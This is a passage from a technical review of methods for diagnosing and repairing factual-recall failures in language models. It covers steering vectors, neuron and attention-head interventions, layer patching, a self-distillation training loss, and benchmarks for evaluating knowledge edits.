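The improvements are large in Chinese, Japanese and Korean, and small in French. Most of the combined improvement comes from the recall vector. Adding the translation vector raised the score by another 5.6 points in Chinese, made no difference in Korean, and lowered the score in Spanish.

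Both vectors may work partly by making the model give a short, direct answer, since the translation prompts and the solved examples both lead to one. Poor translation may not fully explain the errors. Before the edit, the model converted none of the English answers it had found into correct Chinese ones, which is surprisingly bad for a model that can translate. Lu and colleagues also report that the top token in the later layers was often nonsense, such as "WHAT". A vector from a different task with one-word answers would test whether the answer format contributes to the improvement.

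Some of the prompts also contain mistakes, and a wrong answer to one of these is not a retrieval error. For example, the question in one Spanish prompt should be about which language the *Iliad* was written in, but it is about "griego" (Greek) instead.

The vectors beat prompting the model to translate the question into English, answer it, and translate the answer back. Fine-tuning on the training facts and putting five solved examples in the prompt both gave higher overall accuracy than the vectors. The vectors' main advantage is that they need no weight training and don't make every prompt longer.

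### Amplifying the neurons for a fact

A general recall vector is useful when retrieval of many facts fails at the same step. The opposite approach strengthens the neurons for one particular fact. *Unveiling Factual Recall Behaviors of Large Language Models through Knowledge Neurons* (2024) tested this on two-hop questions, which require two facts in sequence. For example, to name the chairperson of the Holden Caprice's manufacturer, a model has to recall that General Motors makes the car and that Mary Barra chairs General Motors.

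The experiment used 1,072 questions whose two facts the models could recall separately. When a model failed on the combined question, the researchers multiplied the activations of the neurons for one or both facts by a constant greater than 1. The table shows the percentage of failed questions that this corrected:

| Amplified neurons | Mistral-7B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| For the first fact | 18.2% | 19.6% | 21.2% |
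| For the second fact | 28.6% | 30.4% | 34.5% |
| For both facts | 31.1% | 35.0% | 38.1% |
| Random neurons | 2.7% | 17.8% | 0.9% |

The researchers conclude that more than a third of the failures come from failed retrieval. The average is that high, but they don't account for the control, in which amplifying random neurons in Llama 2 corrected about half as many questions as amplifying the right ones. The reported accuracy gains also don't match the percentages of errors corrected. Correcting 38.1% of Llama 3's errors should raise its accuracy from 69% by almost 12 points, but the reported gain is 8.

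Finding the neurons also requires the right answer. The method scores each neuron by how much the probability of the right answer $y^*$ grows as the neuron's activation rises from zero to its normal value $\bar{w}$:

$$\text{Attr}(w) = \bar{w} \int_{0}^{1} \frac{\partial P(y^* \mid w = \beta \bar{w})}{\partial w}\, d\beta$$

Someone who knows $y^*$ already has the answer the edit is meant to produce. This circularity is greatest for the second fact, because its answer, Mary Barra, is also the answer to the two-hop question. Amplifying neurons chosen for promoting "Mary Barra" should make that answer more likely whether or not it improves recall.

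The results for the first fact are more informative. Its neurons promote "General Motors", which isn't the final answer, yet amplifying them corrected about a fifth of the failures. In Mistral and Llama 3, amplifying random neurons corrected far fewer. These results suggest that some two-hop questions fail because the model doesn't retrieve the intermediate fact strongly enough.

Some evidence suggests that these neurons are tied to facts and not just to words. The neurons for the fact that Paris is the capital of France were more active on prompts about France's capital than when the model predicted "Paris" for another reason, such as the location of the Louvre.

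The method has little practical use for correcting errors because it needs the answer in advance, and finding the neurons took 96 GPU-hours per model. It works better for diagnosing whether stronger recall of a known fact would have fixed an error.

### Neurons that predict errors

If some neurons are associated with errors in general, a method could adjust their activations without knowing the right answer to each question. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, looked for such neurons in six models. They measured each neuron's contribution to right and wrong answers on TriviaQA, then trained a linear classifier to tell the two apart from these contributions, with a penalty that pushes most of its weights to zero. Fewer than 0.1% of neurons kept a nonzero weight.

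Classifiers using these neurons detected wrong TriviaQA answers with 70% to 84% accuracy, compared with 56% to 68% for classifiers using the same number of random neurons. They usually worked on other datasets too, but in Llama-3.1-8B they did worse than the random-neuron classifiers on questions about invented entities.

Gao and colleagues then multiplied the activations of neurons that predicted errors by factors from 0 to 3. Stronger activation generally made the models more willing to accept false premises, follow misleading text, agree with incorrect feedback and obey harmful instructions. The researchers interpret this as *over-compliance*, a tendency to satisfy a request even when that means being untruthful. Suppressing these neurons might therefore make a model decline a question it can't answer, but wouldn't make it retrieve the right answer.

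A later replication, *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026), found neurons that predicted errors in two models with 4 billion parameters, but suppressing them did not improve accuracy. In Gemma 3 4B, suppressing nine of these neurons lowered accuracy on TriviaQA from 49.6% to 47.2%. Suppressing random neurons in the same layers lowered it to 48.2%. In the medical model MedGemma, accuracy on biomedical questions fell from 48.6% to 47.7%.

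Cavus and colleagues treat this as confirmation that the neurons have a causal effect, but the effect is small and in the wrong direction for a correction. Their scoring counted refusals as wrong, so some of the decline could come from the model answering "I don't know" more often. They also suppressed every neuron with a non-zero weight in the classifier, which may have included neurons associated with right answers, whereas Gao and colleagues changed only those that predicted errors.

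The selection is also partly arbitrary. Of the 22 neurons Cavus and colleagues checked in Gemma, 19 correlated above 0.7 with at least one neuron outside the selected set. When several neurons carry nearly the same signal, the classifier's penalty tends to keep one and drop the rest. Resampling the training data often changed which neurons remained. This could explain why the neurons are good predictors but weak targets for an edit, since switching one off leaves its near-duplicates active.

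The neurons also differed between datasets. The sets for TriviaQA and biomedical questions shared four neurons, but no neuron appeared in all three sets.

### Do heads found for one kind of fact serve another?

Attention heads might be more widely useful than neurons, since one head can select countries for many subjects. Yin and colleagues tested whether heads transfer between tasks by training LoFiT's offsets for one task on heads selected for another. On TruthfulQA, using the heads selected for MQuAKE lowered accuracy by 5.8 points in Gemma-7B, 12.3 in Llama 2-7B and 7.7 in Llama 2-13B. These heads also did worse than random ones in all three models, though not always by much.

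Transfer worked better in the other direction. On MQuAKE, heads selected for TruthfulQA lost only 0.7 to 2.8 points and beat random heads in every model. So heads selected for one task can help with another, but this isn't guaranteed, even when both tasks involve factual questions.

In *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-2 and Pythia-6.9B a false statement, such as that Australia's official language is Indonesian, and then prompted each model to complete the same sentence. Certain attention heads raise the true answer's score relative to the false one's. Multiplying the attention of two such heads in GPT-2 by 10 increased the number of true answers from 412 to 5,274 out of 10,000.

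Campregher and colleagues found that these heads seem to suppress copying from the prompt, whether the copied answer is true or false, rather than strengthen factual recall. When the prompt stated the *true* fact first, strengthening the same heads made the models less likely to repeat it. With a factor of 10, accuracy fell below 70% in both models. An engineer who tested the edit only on false statements would wrongly conclude that it makes the model more factual.

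The heads' effects also depended on the type of answer. In Pythia, one influential head had a strong effect for places and languages but hardly any for organizations. Another supported the false answer for places and the true one for languages. Its average effect over the whole dataset was close to zero, so a search based on averages would miss it. In GPT-2, the main heads' effects varied in strength but were always in the same direction. Campregher and colleagues suggest that heads become more specialized in larger models, although comparing two models from different families can't establish this.

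Neither study tested whether heads that correct one relation, such as a landmark's country, also correct another, such as a person's birthplace. Until someone does, it is safer to assume that heads need to be selected again for each type of answer.

### How reliably steering vectors carry over

Even with the right heads, a vector that works on average can fail on many individual questions. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) compares vectors built from seven types of prompt. All seven had the intended effect on average, but the effect varied widely between inputs and was often reversed. No type of prompt was clearly best.

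When correcting facts, an improvement in accuracy can hide new errors. If a vector corrects 30 answers and makes 10 correct answers wrong, the number of correct answers rises by 20, but specificity has suffered. Lu et al. and Yin et al. mainly report overall accuracy, so their results don't show how many correct answers their edits changed.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work in which steering vectors often carried over poorly to new types of prompt, or even to slightly reworded ones. Strengthening the vectors is not a simple remedy, because in the work the paper reviews, large strengths damaged the quality of the model's writing, although moderate ones reduced MMLU scores by only a couple of percentage points. Lu and colleagues similarly limited the strength of their recall vector to 5 because higher values added too much noise.

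Braun and colleagues found that steering was more effective when the difference vectors from each pair of contrasting examples pointed in similar directions. Their average then represents a direction that most of the examples share. An engineer can compute this similarity before trying the edit to predict whether the vector will work. If the differences for "select the country" point in many directions, a single vector is unlikely to correct most countries.

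Similarity between finished vectors seems to predict transfer less reliably. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) tested vectors that make a model more likely to acknowledge, in its written reasoning, a hint in the prompt. In Gemma-3 12B, one vector worked on other datasets even though it pointed in a different direction from their vectors. In Qwen-3.5 9B, vectors from different datasets were moderately similar, but they worked consistently only on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Vectors from every dataset worked there, so success depended more on the test questions than on the vector's source. Acknowledging a hint is very different from recalling a fact, so this evidence is only indirect.

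Lu and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on factual recall. In a separate test, they built their vectors from some relations and applied them to others. The vectors again did much better than translating the question and answer in separate prompts, and were competitive with fine-tuning. A vector that strengthens a shared step of recall should transfer in this way, although the evidence comes from one small model and only ten relations.

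## When the fact is stored but reaches the wrong layer

A model can recall a fact when asked directly and still fail a longer question that depends on it. Suppose a model can say that the Colosseum is in Italy and that Italy's currency is the euro, but answers "pound" when asked for the currency of the country where the Colosseum is. To answer correctly without writing out intermediate steps, the model has to find "Italy" and then use it to find "euro". The computation passes through the layers only once, so "Italy" has to appear before the layers that can look up a country's currency. A *routing error* occurs when "Italy" appears in a layer where the model can't use it.

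Researchers call the intermediate answer, here "Italy", the *bridge entity*. Models often fail to combine facts that they know separately. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3 8B on questions that combine two to four facts. Among the questions for which the model could recall every fact separately, it got 41% of the two-hop questions and 59% of the four-hop questions wrong. Some of these failures may have causes other than routing.

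### Feeding a later vector to an earlier layer

In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) tried to find the layers where each hop happens. One of their prompts is "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the bridge entity is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. They used *Patchscopes*, which inserts a vector into a second prompt designed to make the model describe an entity. They then read what the model wrote.

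The bridge entity was readable at "Imagine" in 41% to 78% of cases, depending on the model and whether it answered correctly. It usually appeared there in the early layers, while the final answer appeared at the last token in the middle or upper layers. The second lookup can therefore use only facts available in the upper layers, and some facts may be available only in lower layers.

If so, the bridge entity should appear later in failed runs than in successful ones. In Llama 3 8B, it first appeared at layer 8.9 on average in successful runs and at layer 11.9 in failed ones. But in two of the six models it appeared slightly earlier in failed runs, so lateness probably doesn't explain every failure.

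*Back-patching* tests the idea more directly. Biran and colleagues recorded a token's vector at a later layer $\ell_s$, ran the same prompt again, and put the vector into the same token at an earlier layer $\ell_t$:

$$\tilde{h}^{\ell_t} \leftarrow h^{\ell_s}, \qquad \ell_t < \ell_s$$

The vector then passes through the layers between $\ell_t$ and $\ell_s$ a second time, which gives the model another chance to use the facts in them. They tried this on questions that the model got wrong even though it could answer each hop separately. Depending on the model and the token, at least one pair of layers produced the right answer for 32% to 66% of these questions.

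A model with 32 layers has 496 such pairs, and Biran and colleagues counted a question as corrected if any of them worked. Someone who doesn't already know the answer can't tell which pair to use. The researchers also report that back-patching succeeded on 100% of the questions the model had answered correctly, but this too required only one successful pair, so it doesn't show how many of those answers a fixed pair would make wrong. They acknowledge that the method isn't practical for answering questions and that letting the model reason in writing would work far better.

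*Back Attention* (2025) builds a similar shortcut into the model. After an ordinary pass, lower layers can attend to vectors from higher ones. A one-layer transformer trained from scratch with this addition learned faster than one without it. Unlike back-patching, back attention requires new weights and training.

The order of the hops is also less clear for longer questions. Liu and colleagues found the expected order on two-hop questions, but on four-hop questions in Llama 3 8B, the final answer became readable at the last token around layer 4, before the first bridge entity became readable at the subject. Readings from early layers are noisy, although this result held after their filtering. They suggest that early layers recall many related facts at once and later attention selects among them. If this explanation is right, some failures on long questions come from weak recall or poor selection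 instead of a bridge entity that appears too late.

### Facts that a model can recite but not use

Facts learned in pretraining are hard to study because nobody knows when the model learned them. In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on new facts from a biomedical database and an academic one, and tracked when the facts became usable. Before fine-tuning, the models correctly answered no more than 6% of sampled questions about these facts.

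The training questions each ask for a single fact. One example is "Which gene or protein is expressed in embryo?", with the answer IGFBP3, and another asks which drug targets IGFBP3, with the answer Mecasermin. The test questions, which never appear in training, come in two types:

- A *chaining* question combines two facts in sequence: "Which drug targets the genes or proteins that are expressed in embryo?" The bridge entity is IGFBP3 and the answer is Mecasermin.
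- An *intersection* question asks what two facts have in common, such as which protein carries both of two drugs. Its answer is also the answer to both training questions, so it is much easier.

Dai and colleagues trained six Qwen and Llama models on 1,000 facts at once, for 50 passes through the data. The models could then recite 98.6% to 99.8% of the biomedical facts. They answered 77% to 87% of the intersection questions but only 8% to 18% of the chaining questions. Larger models were only slightly better at chaining.

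In other runs, they taught a model only the facts needed for one question. Chaining accuracy was higher in these runs, partly because the marking rule was more lenient. It reached 32% for Qwen-2.5-3B with LoRA and 61% when they trained all its weights. The model also learned to recite the facts before it learned to use them. With LoRA, it had memorized them after about 11 passes on average. In the runs where it learned to answer the chaining question, it did so reliably from about pass 17.

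### The self-patching scan

To find out whether the missing information was somewhere in the network, Dai and colleagues used *self-patching*, which resembles back-patching but can move a vector up as well as down. It needs no successful run. The scan has five steps:

1. Give the fine-tuned model the chaining question and record the vectors of the first fact's subject, "embryo", at every layer.
2. Choose a source layer and a target layer.
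3. Run the same question again. At the target layer, replace the subject's vectors with those from the source layer.
4. Let the model finish and compare its answer with the right one.
5. Repeat for every pair of layers.

Qwen-2.5-3B has 36 layers, so the scan gives a grid of 1,296 results. On the diagonal, the source and target are the same layer, which leaves the model unchanged. A success off the diagonal means the subject's vector from one layer produces the right answer when placed at another.

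Dai and colleagues repeated the scan throughout training in the runs with only a few facts. Before the model had memorized the facts, patching rarely helped. Around the time it memorized them, patching some pairs away from the diagonal began to produce the right answer. In successful runs, this region grew until it covered the diagonal, so the model could answer without a patch. In failed runs, the region stopped growing before it covered the diagonal.

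They think it stops because the training loss covers only the single facts. Once the model can recite those, the loss is close to zero, so training changes little else. This plausibly explains the delay, but not why some runs continue to improve and others don't.

The map can also show a usable vector before the model can answer without a patch. In 26 Llama-3.1-8B runs that eventually succeeded, the unpatched model could answer at the time of memorization in only 12% of cases, but at least one patch fully restored the answer at that point in 73%.

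### How much the best patch shows

The headline result comes from scans of the models trained on 1,000 facts. Here is the accuracy on chaining questions for the biomedical facts:

| Model | No help | Chain of thought | Unrelated vector | Best self-patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 7.8% | 13.2% | 15.0% | 44.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 11.4% | 28.8% | 18.4% | 54.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 12.4% | 39.0% | 19.4% | 50.4% |
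| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.6% | – | 20.7% | 40.4% |

In the chain-of-thought condition, the prompt includes an instruction to write two reasoning steps before the answer. The next column gives results for a control in which Dai and colleagues inserted the subject's vector from a different, randomly chosen question.

The 54.2% for Qwen-2.5-3B is an upper bound on what moving these vectors could achieve, because a question counts as correct if any pair of layers in the grid gives the right answer. A usable method would have to choose the pair without knowing the answer, and would score lower. The chain-of-thought score doesn't depend on this kind of selection, so the comparison between the two columns favors moving the vectors. The chain-of-thought score may also be too low, since any reply without the label "Answer:" counts as wrong.

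The control with unrelated vectors is weaker than it looks because it puts each vector back only at the layer it came from, which allows 36 attempts per question, while the full scan allows 1,260 real moves. If every attempt had an independent 0.05% chance of producing the right answer by accident, 36 attempts would succeed at least once in 2% of cases and 1,260 attempts in 47%. Neighbouring pairs of layers have similar effects, so the full scan's true advantage from extra attempts must be much smaller, but a proper control would still put the unrelated vectors through the full scan. Even with 36 attempts, unrelated vectors added about 7 points for Qwen-2.5-3B, which suggests that some of the successes are accidental.

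Two other checks give better support. In about 500 runs of Qwen-2.5-7B that had memorized their facts but never learned to use them, patching the subject's tokens corrected 64% of the answers, compared with 14% for patching a random position and 20% for patching the words for either relation. This comparison is informative if each position had the same number of attempts, which seems likely.

Dai and colleagues also took the subject's vector from the single-fact question and inserted it into the chaining question. Mostly the same pairs of layers worked as before (a correlation of 0.80 across pairs), so the useful vector doesn't depend on the wording of the chaining question.

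Most of the successful patches moved vectors from early or late layers into the middle layers. Biran and colleagues' explanation predicts that moving late vectors down should help, but not that moving early vectors up should, since that skips layers instead of repeating them. Dai and colleagues think the information exists in both early and late layers but doesn't match what the middle layers need for the second lookup. They conclude that the problem isn't simply that the information arrives late.

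### Where fine-tuning puts a new fact

Activation patching has a drawback for this question, because replacing a vector also erases everything that earlier layers had put into it. Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, swapped weights instead. They took a model before and after fine-tuning and combined the two. For each token $t$ and each weight matrix $c$, a switch $\gamma_c(t)$ chooses the version:

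$$\tilde{\theta}_c(t) = \begin{cases} \theta_c^{\text{pretrained}} & \text{if } \gamma_c(t) = 0 \\ \theta_c^{\text{fine-tuned}} & \text{if } \gamma_c(t) = 1 \end{cases}$$

For example, the combined model might use the fine-tuned weights only while processing an actor's name. If it then correctly outputs a fact that only the fine-tuned model had learned, the weight changes responsible must take effect at the name.

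Nief and colleagues trained four small models on invented films with real actors, then had them complete sentences such as "Keanu Reeves starred in a movie with". They counted an answer as correct if it was among the model's top five tokens. Using the fine-tuned weights at both the actor's name and the last token recovered nearly all of the fine-tuned model's accuracy, while using them everywhere else recovered almost none.

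In some cases, the fine-tuned weights were needed at only one of the two positions. At the name, they can enrich its vector with the co-star, which the original model then extracts as usual. At the last token, they can supply the co-star even though the name's vector contains nothing about the new film. Nief and colleagues call this second route *recall*, and it was much stronger in Gemma and Llama 3 than in GPT-2 XL and Pythia.

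They then looked for the weights behind the recall route in Gemma and Llama 3. Most of the effect came from the attention output matrix and the MLPs in the last quarter of the layers. The rest of the attention block needed to have learned the type of sentence, but not the particular fact. The pattern for the two positions in Gemma was similar but weaker on twenty Wikipedia articles about recent films.

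This could explain why a model can reproduce a new fact but can't combine it with other facts. If training stores the co-star in the last layers at the last token, the model can output the co-star's name but has almost no layers left to look up the co-star's birthplace. A fact that enriches the actor's vector early would be available in time for that second lookup. Nief and colleagues tested only single facts, so this explanation is still a hypothesis. Training new facts into only the early-to-middle MLPs and checking whether chaining improves could test this. Guo and colleagues found that edits to fact lookup modules carried over best to multiple-choice questions, which makes the test worth trying.

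The upper layers may also be unable to do the second lookup, regardless of which vector reaches them. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that training a transformer on single facts teaches its upper layers only to turn a finished answer into a word, whereas two-hop questions need those layers to look up another fact. Under both explanations, back-patching should help because it returns the bridge entity to layers that can do the lookup.

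Correcting a retrieval error might not require changing the stored facts. *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (Huang, Nichani and colleagues, 2026) proves that a one-layer transformer can learn to retrieve facts from a frozen MLP by training only its attention, provided the model first writes out the relation. The proof concerns a simplified model, but it is consistent with the idea that some retrieval errors require changing attention rather than the MLPs that hold the facts.

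### Training one layer to resemble another

Dai and colleagues turned their diagnosis into a training loss, *layer-wise representation self-distillation*. It pulls the subject's vector at a middle layer towards its vector at a later layer of the same model, while the model trains on single facts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{answer}} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{i \in T}\frac{\big\lVert h_i^{\text{middle}} - \text{sg}(h_i^{\text{later}})\big\rVert^2}{\big\lVert h_i^{\text{later}}\big\rVert^2}$$

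Here $T$ is the set of the subject's tokens, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the added term. The function sg, for "stop gradient", treats the later vector as a fixed target, so the added term changes only the middle layer and the layers below it. Dividing by the target's squared length makes the term comparable between models.

The middle layer is halfway through the network and the later one three-quarters of the way, which means layers 18 and 27 in Qwen-2.5-3B. Training uses no chaining questions, and the finished model needs no patches. These are the results with $\lambda = 1$, averaged over three runs:

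| Model | Chaining, ordinary training | Chaining, with the added loss | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 8.5% | 16.6% | 95% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 9.6% | 18.7% | 95% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8.9% | 10.6% | 19% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 13.2% | 15.7% | 19% |

The models could still recite about 98% to 99% of the facts. The added loss did better in all 12 pairs of runs with the same random seed, but the relative gains start from a low base. Chaining accuracy rose by 8 to 9 percentage points in the Qwen models and about 2 in the Llama models, and more than 80% of answers were still wrong. For Qwen-2.5-3B, asking for written reasoning after ordinary training had given 28.8% accuracy.

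Like Yu and colleagues' layer-wise loss, this one doesn't confine the weight changes to a located module, since Dai and colleagues trained LoRA additions in every layer. However, they did run the control that Yu and colleagues lacked, by applying the same loss in other places. Here are the results for Qwen-2.5-3B:

| What the loss pulls | Chaining | Facts recited |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (ordinary training) | 10.2% | 99.5% |
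| Layer 18 towards layer 27 | 18.7% | 97.8% |
| Layer 11 towards layer 18 | 15.3% | 95.4% |
| Layer 18 towards layer 11 | 15.9% | 94.3% |
| Layer 18 towards layer 9 | 1.7% | 26.1% |
| Layer 25 towards layer 32 | 11.7% | 98.8% |
| Layer 11 towards layer 18, at the tokens before the subject | 10.1% | 99.4% |

Where the loss is applied clearly matters. The loss had no effect at the tokens just before the subject and very little between two late layers. This is some of the better evidence that a diagnosis can improve training, because only the location changed, not the loss or the training data. Dai and colleagues chose layers 18 and 27 using this model's test questions, which may have inflated its score slightly, but for the other three models they used layers at the same relative depth.

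The direction of the pull seems to matter less. Pulling layer 18 towards layer 11 helped about as much as pulling layer 11 towards layer 18. If the loss worked by moving information from late layers to the middle, the two directions shouldn't help about equally.

The loss may instead work by keeping the subject's vector stable across several layers. After training, the squared distance between the two aligned vectors on chaining questions was about 0.1% of the target's squared length. In Qwen-2.5-3B, the nine layers between them therefore change the subject's vector very little overall. A lookup at any of those layers would receive almost the same input, so its exact layer would no longer matter. This doesn't explain why pulling layer 18 towards layer 9 ruined even simple recall, which still fell to 51% when Dai and colleagues reduced $\lambda$ to 0.1.

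The chaining questions are an out-of-domain test, but Dai and colleagues don't report whether the added loss damaged facts the models already knew.

### Images that become entities too late

Vision-language models face a similar problem even with simple questions. To say which country a glacier in a photograph is in, a model has to recognize the glacier before it can recall the country. In many of these models, an image encoder turns the photograph into vectors, and an adapter converts them for an existing language model, which processes them together with the question.

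Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *Too Late to Recall*, compared 14 vision-language models with their text-only counterparts. If a model had no such counterpart, they asked the same model the question in text. They counted only questions about images whose subject the model had identified correctly, so misidentified images can't explain the results.

Eleven of the 14 models recalled fewer facts from images than from names. The drop was largest in the LLaVA family, which adds image input to a language model with relatively little training. LLaVA-1.5-13B answered 28% of questions correctly, compared with 44% for its text model. Several of the other drops were 2 to 5 points, and with 1,000 questions per model, the smallest could be due to chance. Gemma 3, which learned from images throughout its training, showed no drop.

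Venhoff and colleagues then examined three LLaVA models with large drops and two models with little or no drop. Given the entity's name in text, all the underlying language models used early layers at the name and later layers at the last token. Given an image, the three LLaVA models used only the later layers at the last token. Linear probes could identify what an image showed from the early layers of Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5-VL, but only from the middle-to-late layers of the LLaVA models, which was too late for the early MLPs responsible for enrichment to process the entity.

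To test this, they took the early MLP outputs at the entity's name from the text model and inserted them into the LLaVA models. They used questions that the text model answered correctly and the LLaVA model didn't. On average, this corrected 35% of the answers, compared with 16% when they inserted the same outputs at random positions.

This supports the claim that the early MLP outputs were missing, but the comparison favours the main method. Venhoff and colleagues inserted the outputs at the position that most favoured the text model's answer, which was always correct in this test, while the random positions were chosen without using that answer.

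Back-patching corrected only 13% of the answers. The researchers fixed the layers in advance, for example copying vectors from layers 6 to 16 into layers 1 to 11. Biran and colleagues' higher success rates came from text questions and different models, so the figures aren't directly comparable. But the low score suggests that success may fall well below the upper bound when the best layers can't be picked for each question.

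Written reasoning is again a simpler remedy. If the model first writes the glacier's name, the early MLPs can process that name as ordinary text. Reasoning raised LLaVA-1.5-13B from 28% to 37%, while its text model gained only 1 point. Pixtral-Large, which has 124 billion parameters, rose from 56% to 71%, nearly matching its text model's 72%. The smaller LLaVA-1.5-7B fell from 19% to 18%, which Venhoff and colleagues attribute to less structured answers.

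## Testing the edit in and out of domain

An edit usually works best on the questions used to make it, so tests further from those questions reveal more about what the edit changed. Suppose an engineer has trained a model to complete "The Colosseum is in the country of" with "Italy" instead of "Rome". These are the possible tests, from nearest to farthest:

| Test | Example | What a failure suggests |
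|---|---|---|
| Trained question | "The Colosseum is in the country of" | The edit is too weak, or the chosen module can't change this answer |
| Paraphrases | "Which country is the Colosseum in?" | The model learned the answer to one wording |
| Similar facts that must not change | The Eiffel Tower's country, the Colosseum's city | The edit promotes "Italy" too widely or disturbs other facts about the subject |
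| Held-out errors of the same kind | Another landmark whose country the model encodes but gets wrong | The edit taught an answer and didn't repair a step of recall |
| Another answer format | A choice between four countries | The edit changed how the model completes one type of sentence |
| Questions that build on the fact | The currency that visitors need | "Italy" appears where the model can't use it for a second lookup |
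| Another dataset or language | The question in Italian | The edit depends on the style or language of the training questions |
| Free-running text | A paragraph about the Colosseum | The model can produce the answer but then contradicts or endlessly repeats it |
| Further edits or training | The original question after 1,000 more corrections | Later changes overwrite the edit |

The tests from the trained question through held-out errors are in-domain, and the next three are out-of-domain. The tests with free-running text and further training show whether the edit would keep working in use.

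A failure on a distant test is hard to interpret unless the edited model passed the nearer ones. If it still answers "Rome" to a paraphrase, a wrong answer about the currency isn't evidence of a routing error. Researchers also need to ask the unedited model every question, because it may already answer some paraphrases correctly, and the currency question is a fair test only if the model can state that Italy uses the euro.

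### Three scores for one edit

Editing studies usually summarize the trained question, its paraphrases and similar facts in three scores. Hase and colleagues scale each of them so that 1 is the best possible result. Let $t$ be the target answer, $s$ the subject, $r$ the original wording of the relation, $r^*$ a paraphrase and $s^*$ a similar subject. With $p$ for probabilities before the edit and $\hat{p}$ for those after it, the paraphrase and neighbourhood scores are:

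$$ \text{paraphrase} = \frac{\hat{p}(t \mid s, r^*) - p(t \mid s, r^*)}{1 - p(t \mid s, r^*)}$$

$$\text{neighbourhood} = 1 - \frac{\big|\hat{p}(t \mid s^*, r) - p(t \mid s^*, r)\big|}{0.5 + \big|p(t \mid s^*, r) - 0.5\big|}$$

The rewrite score, used earlier to compare layers, is the paraphrase formula with the original wording $r$ in place of $r^*$. Each denominator is the largest change that was possible from the starting probability. Here are the scores for the Colosseum edit, with invented probabilities for "Italy":

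| Score | Prompt | Before | After | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite | "The Colosseum is in the country of" | 0.05 | 0.81 | 0.76 / 0.95 = 0.80 |
| Paraphrase | "Which country is the Colosseum in?" | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 / 0.80 = 0.50 |
| Neighbourhood | "The Eiffel Tower is in the country of" | 0.02 | 0.12 | 1 − 0.10 / 0.98 ≈ 0.90 |

The scores don't show whether the model's answer changed. With a paraphrase score of 0.50, "Italy" has a probability of 0.60, so it must be the most likely answer. If the edit had instead raised "Italy" from 0.05 to 0.40 on the trained question while "Rome" stayed at 0.45, the rewrite score would be 0.37 and the model would still answer "Rome".

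Another common version counts the share of cases in which the new answer has a higher probability than the old one. He, Chen and colleagues (2026) score their edits this way in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*. This test is easy to pass. If the new answer, "Italy", has a probability of 0.10, the old answer, "Rome", has 0.09 and "Spain" has 0.30, the edit counts as a success even though the model answers "Spain".

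### When the target is the true answer

The scores come from experiments that insert false answers, and the neighbourhood score doesn't carry over well to corrections. In CounterFact, the neighbours are similar subjects that share the edited fact's original answer. For example, when an edit changes the location of the Autonomous University of Madrid from Spain to Sweden, the score measures whether "Sweden" also becomes more likely for Ripollès, which is in Spain.

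When Hase and colleagues strengthened true answers, they made the true answer the target of the rewrite and paraphrase scores, but the neighbourhood score still measured the probability of the false answer, "Sweden". An edit that made the model answer "Spain" for every place could therefore get a nearly perfect neighbourhood score, because it wouldn't make "Sweden" more likely for any of them.

To test a correction, researchers should instead measure the target at subjects with a *different* true answer, such as the Eiffel Tower in the table. For subjects that share the answer, the formula can score an improvement as damage. For example, if the edit raises "Italy" from 0.60 to 0.90 for the Trevi Fountain, the model has improved, but the formula gives $1 - 0.30/0.60 = 0.50$.

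The test should also include questions for which the old wrong answer is correct. For example, an edit that corrects the Colosseum's country by suppressing "Rome" could make the model get the Colosseum's city wrong. The simplest safeguard is to report, alongside the scores, how many wrong answers the edit corrected and how many right answers it made wrong.

### Questions that build on the fact

A changed fact should also change the answers that follow from it. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, built a benchmark called RippleEdits to measure this. One of their edits gives the musician Prince a new sibling. They then test six things:

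- whether logical consequences hold, for example that the new sibling also has Prince as a sibling
- whether the model can use facts about the new sibling, such as the sibling's profession
- whether it can reach the fact from elsewhere, for example when asked for the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records
- whether the edit works for the name "Prince Roger Nelson"
- whether Prince still has his other siblings
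- whether unrelated facts about him, such as who his mother is, stay the same

The benchmark covers 2,000 recent facts, 1,000 random ones and 1,000 about popular subjects, with about 19 to 27 test questions for each edit. Cohen and colleagues scored only edits that worked on the original prompt and test questions for which the model knew the relevant facts before the edit. Even so, the average scores of weight-editing methods ranged from 38% to 66%.

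Edited models handled aliases well, with at least 87% accuracy in every setting, but had trouble with unrelated facts about the same subject. In GPT-2 XL, only 37.6% of the answers about those facts were still right after a ROME edit. Most of the 200 ROME failures in LLaMA that Cohen and colleagues examined involved new damage. The model gave its old answer in only about a fifth of them. In 45% it declined to answer, for example by calling the matter unknown, and in the rest it gave a wrong answer or unrelated text.

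Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *MQuAKE*, concentrated on questions that combine two to four facts. If an edit makes Rishi Sunak the British prime minister, the model should also change its answer when asked who is married to the prime minister. They kept only chains of facts that GPT-J could recall one at a time. This table shows the results for 3,000 questions built on false facts:

| GPT-J with | Edited facts recalled | Combined questions | Combined questions, with written reasoning |
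|---|---|---|---|
| No edit (original answers) | – | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| ROME | 88.3% | 7.4% | 19.9% |
| MEMIT | 96.2% | 7.0% | 11.8% |
| MEND | 73.2% | 8.0% | 11.7% |

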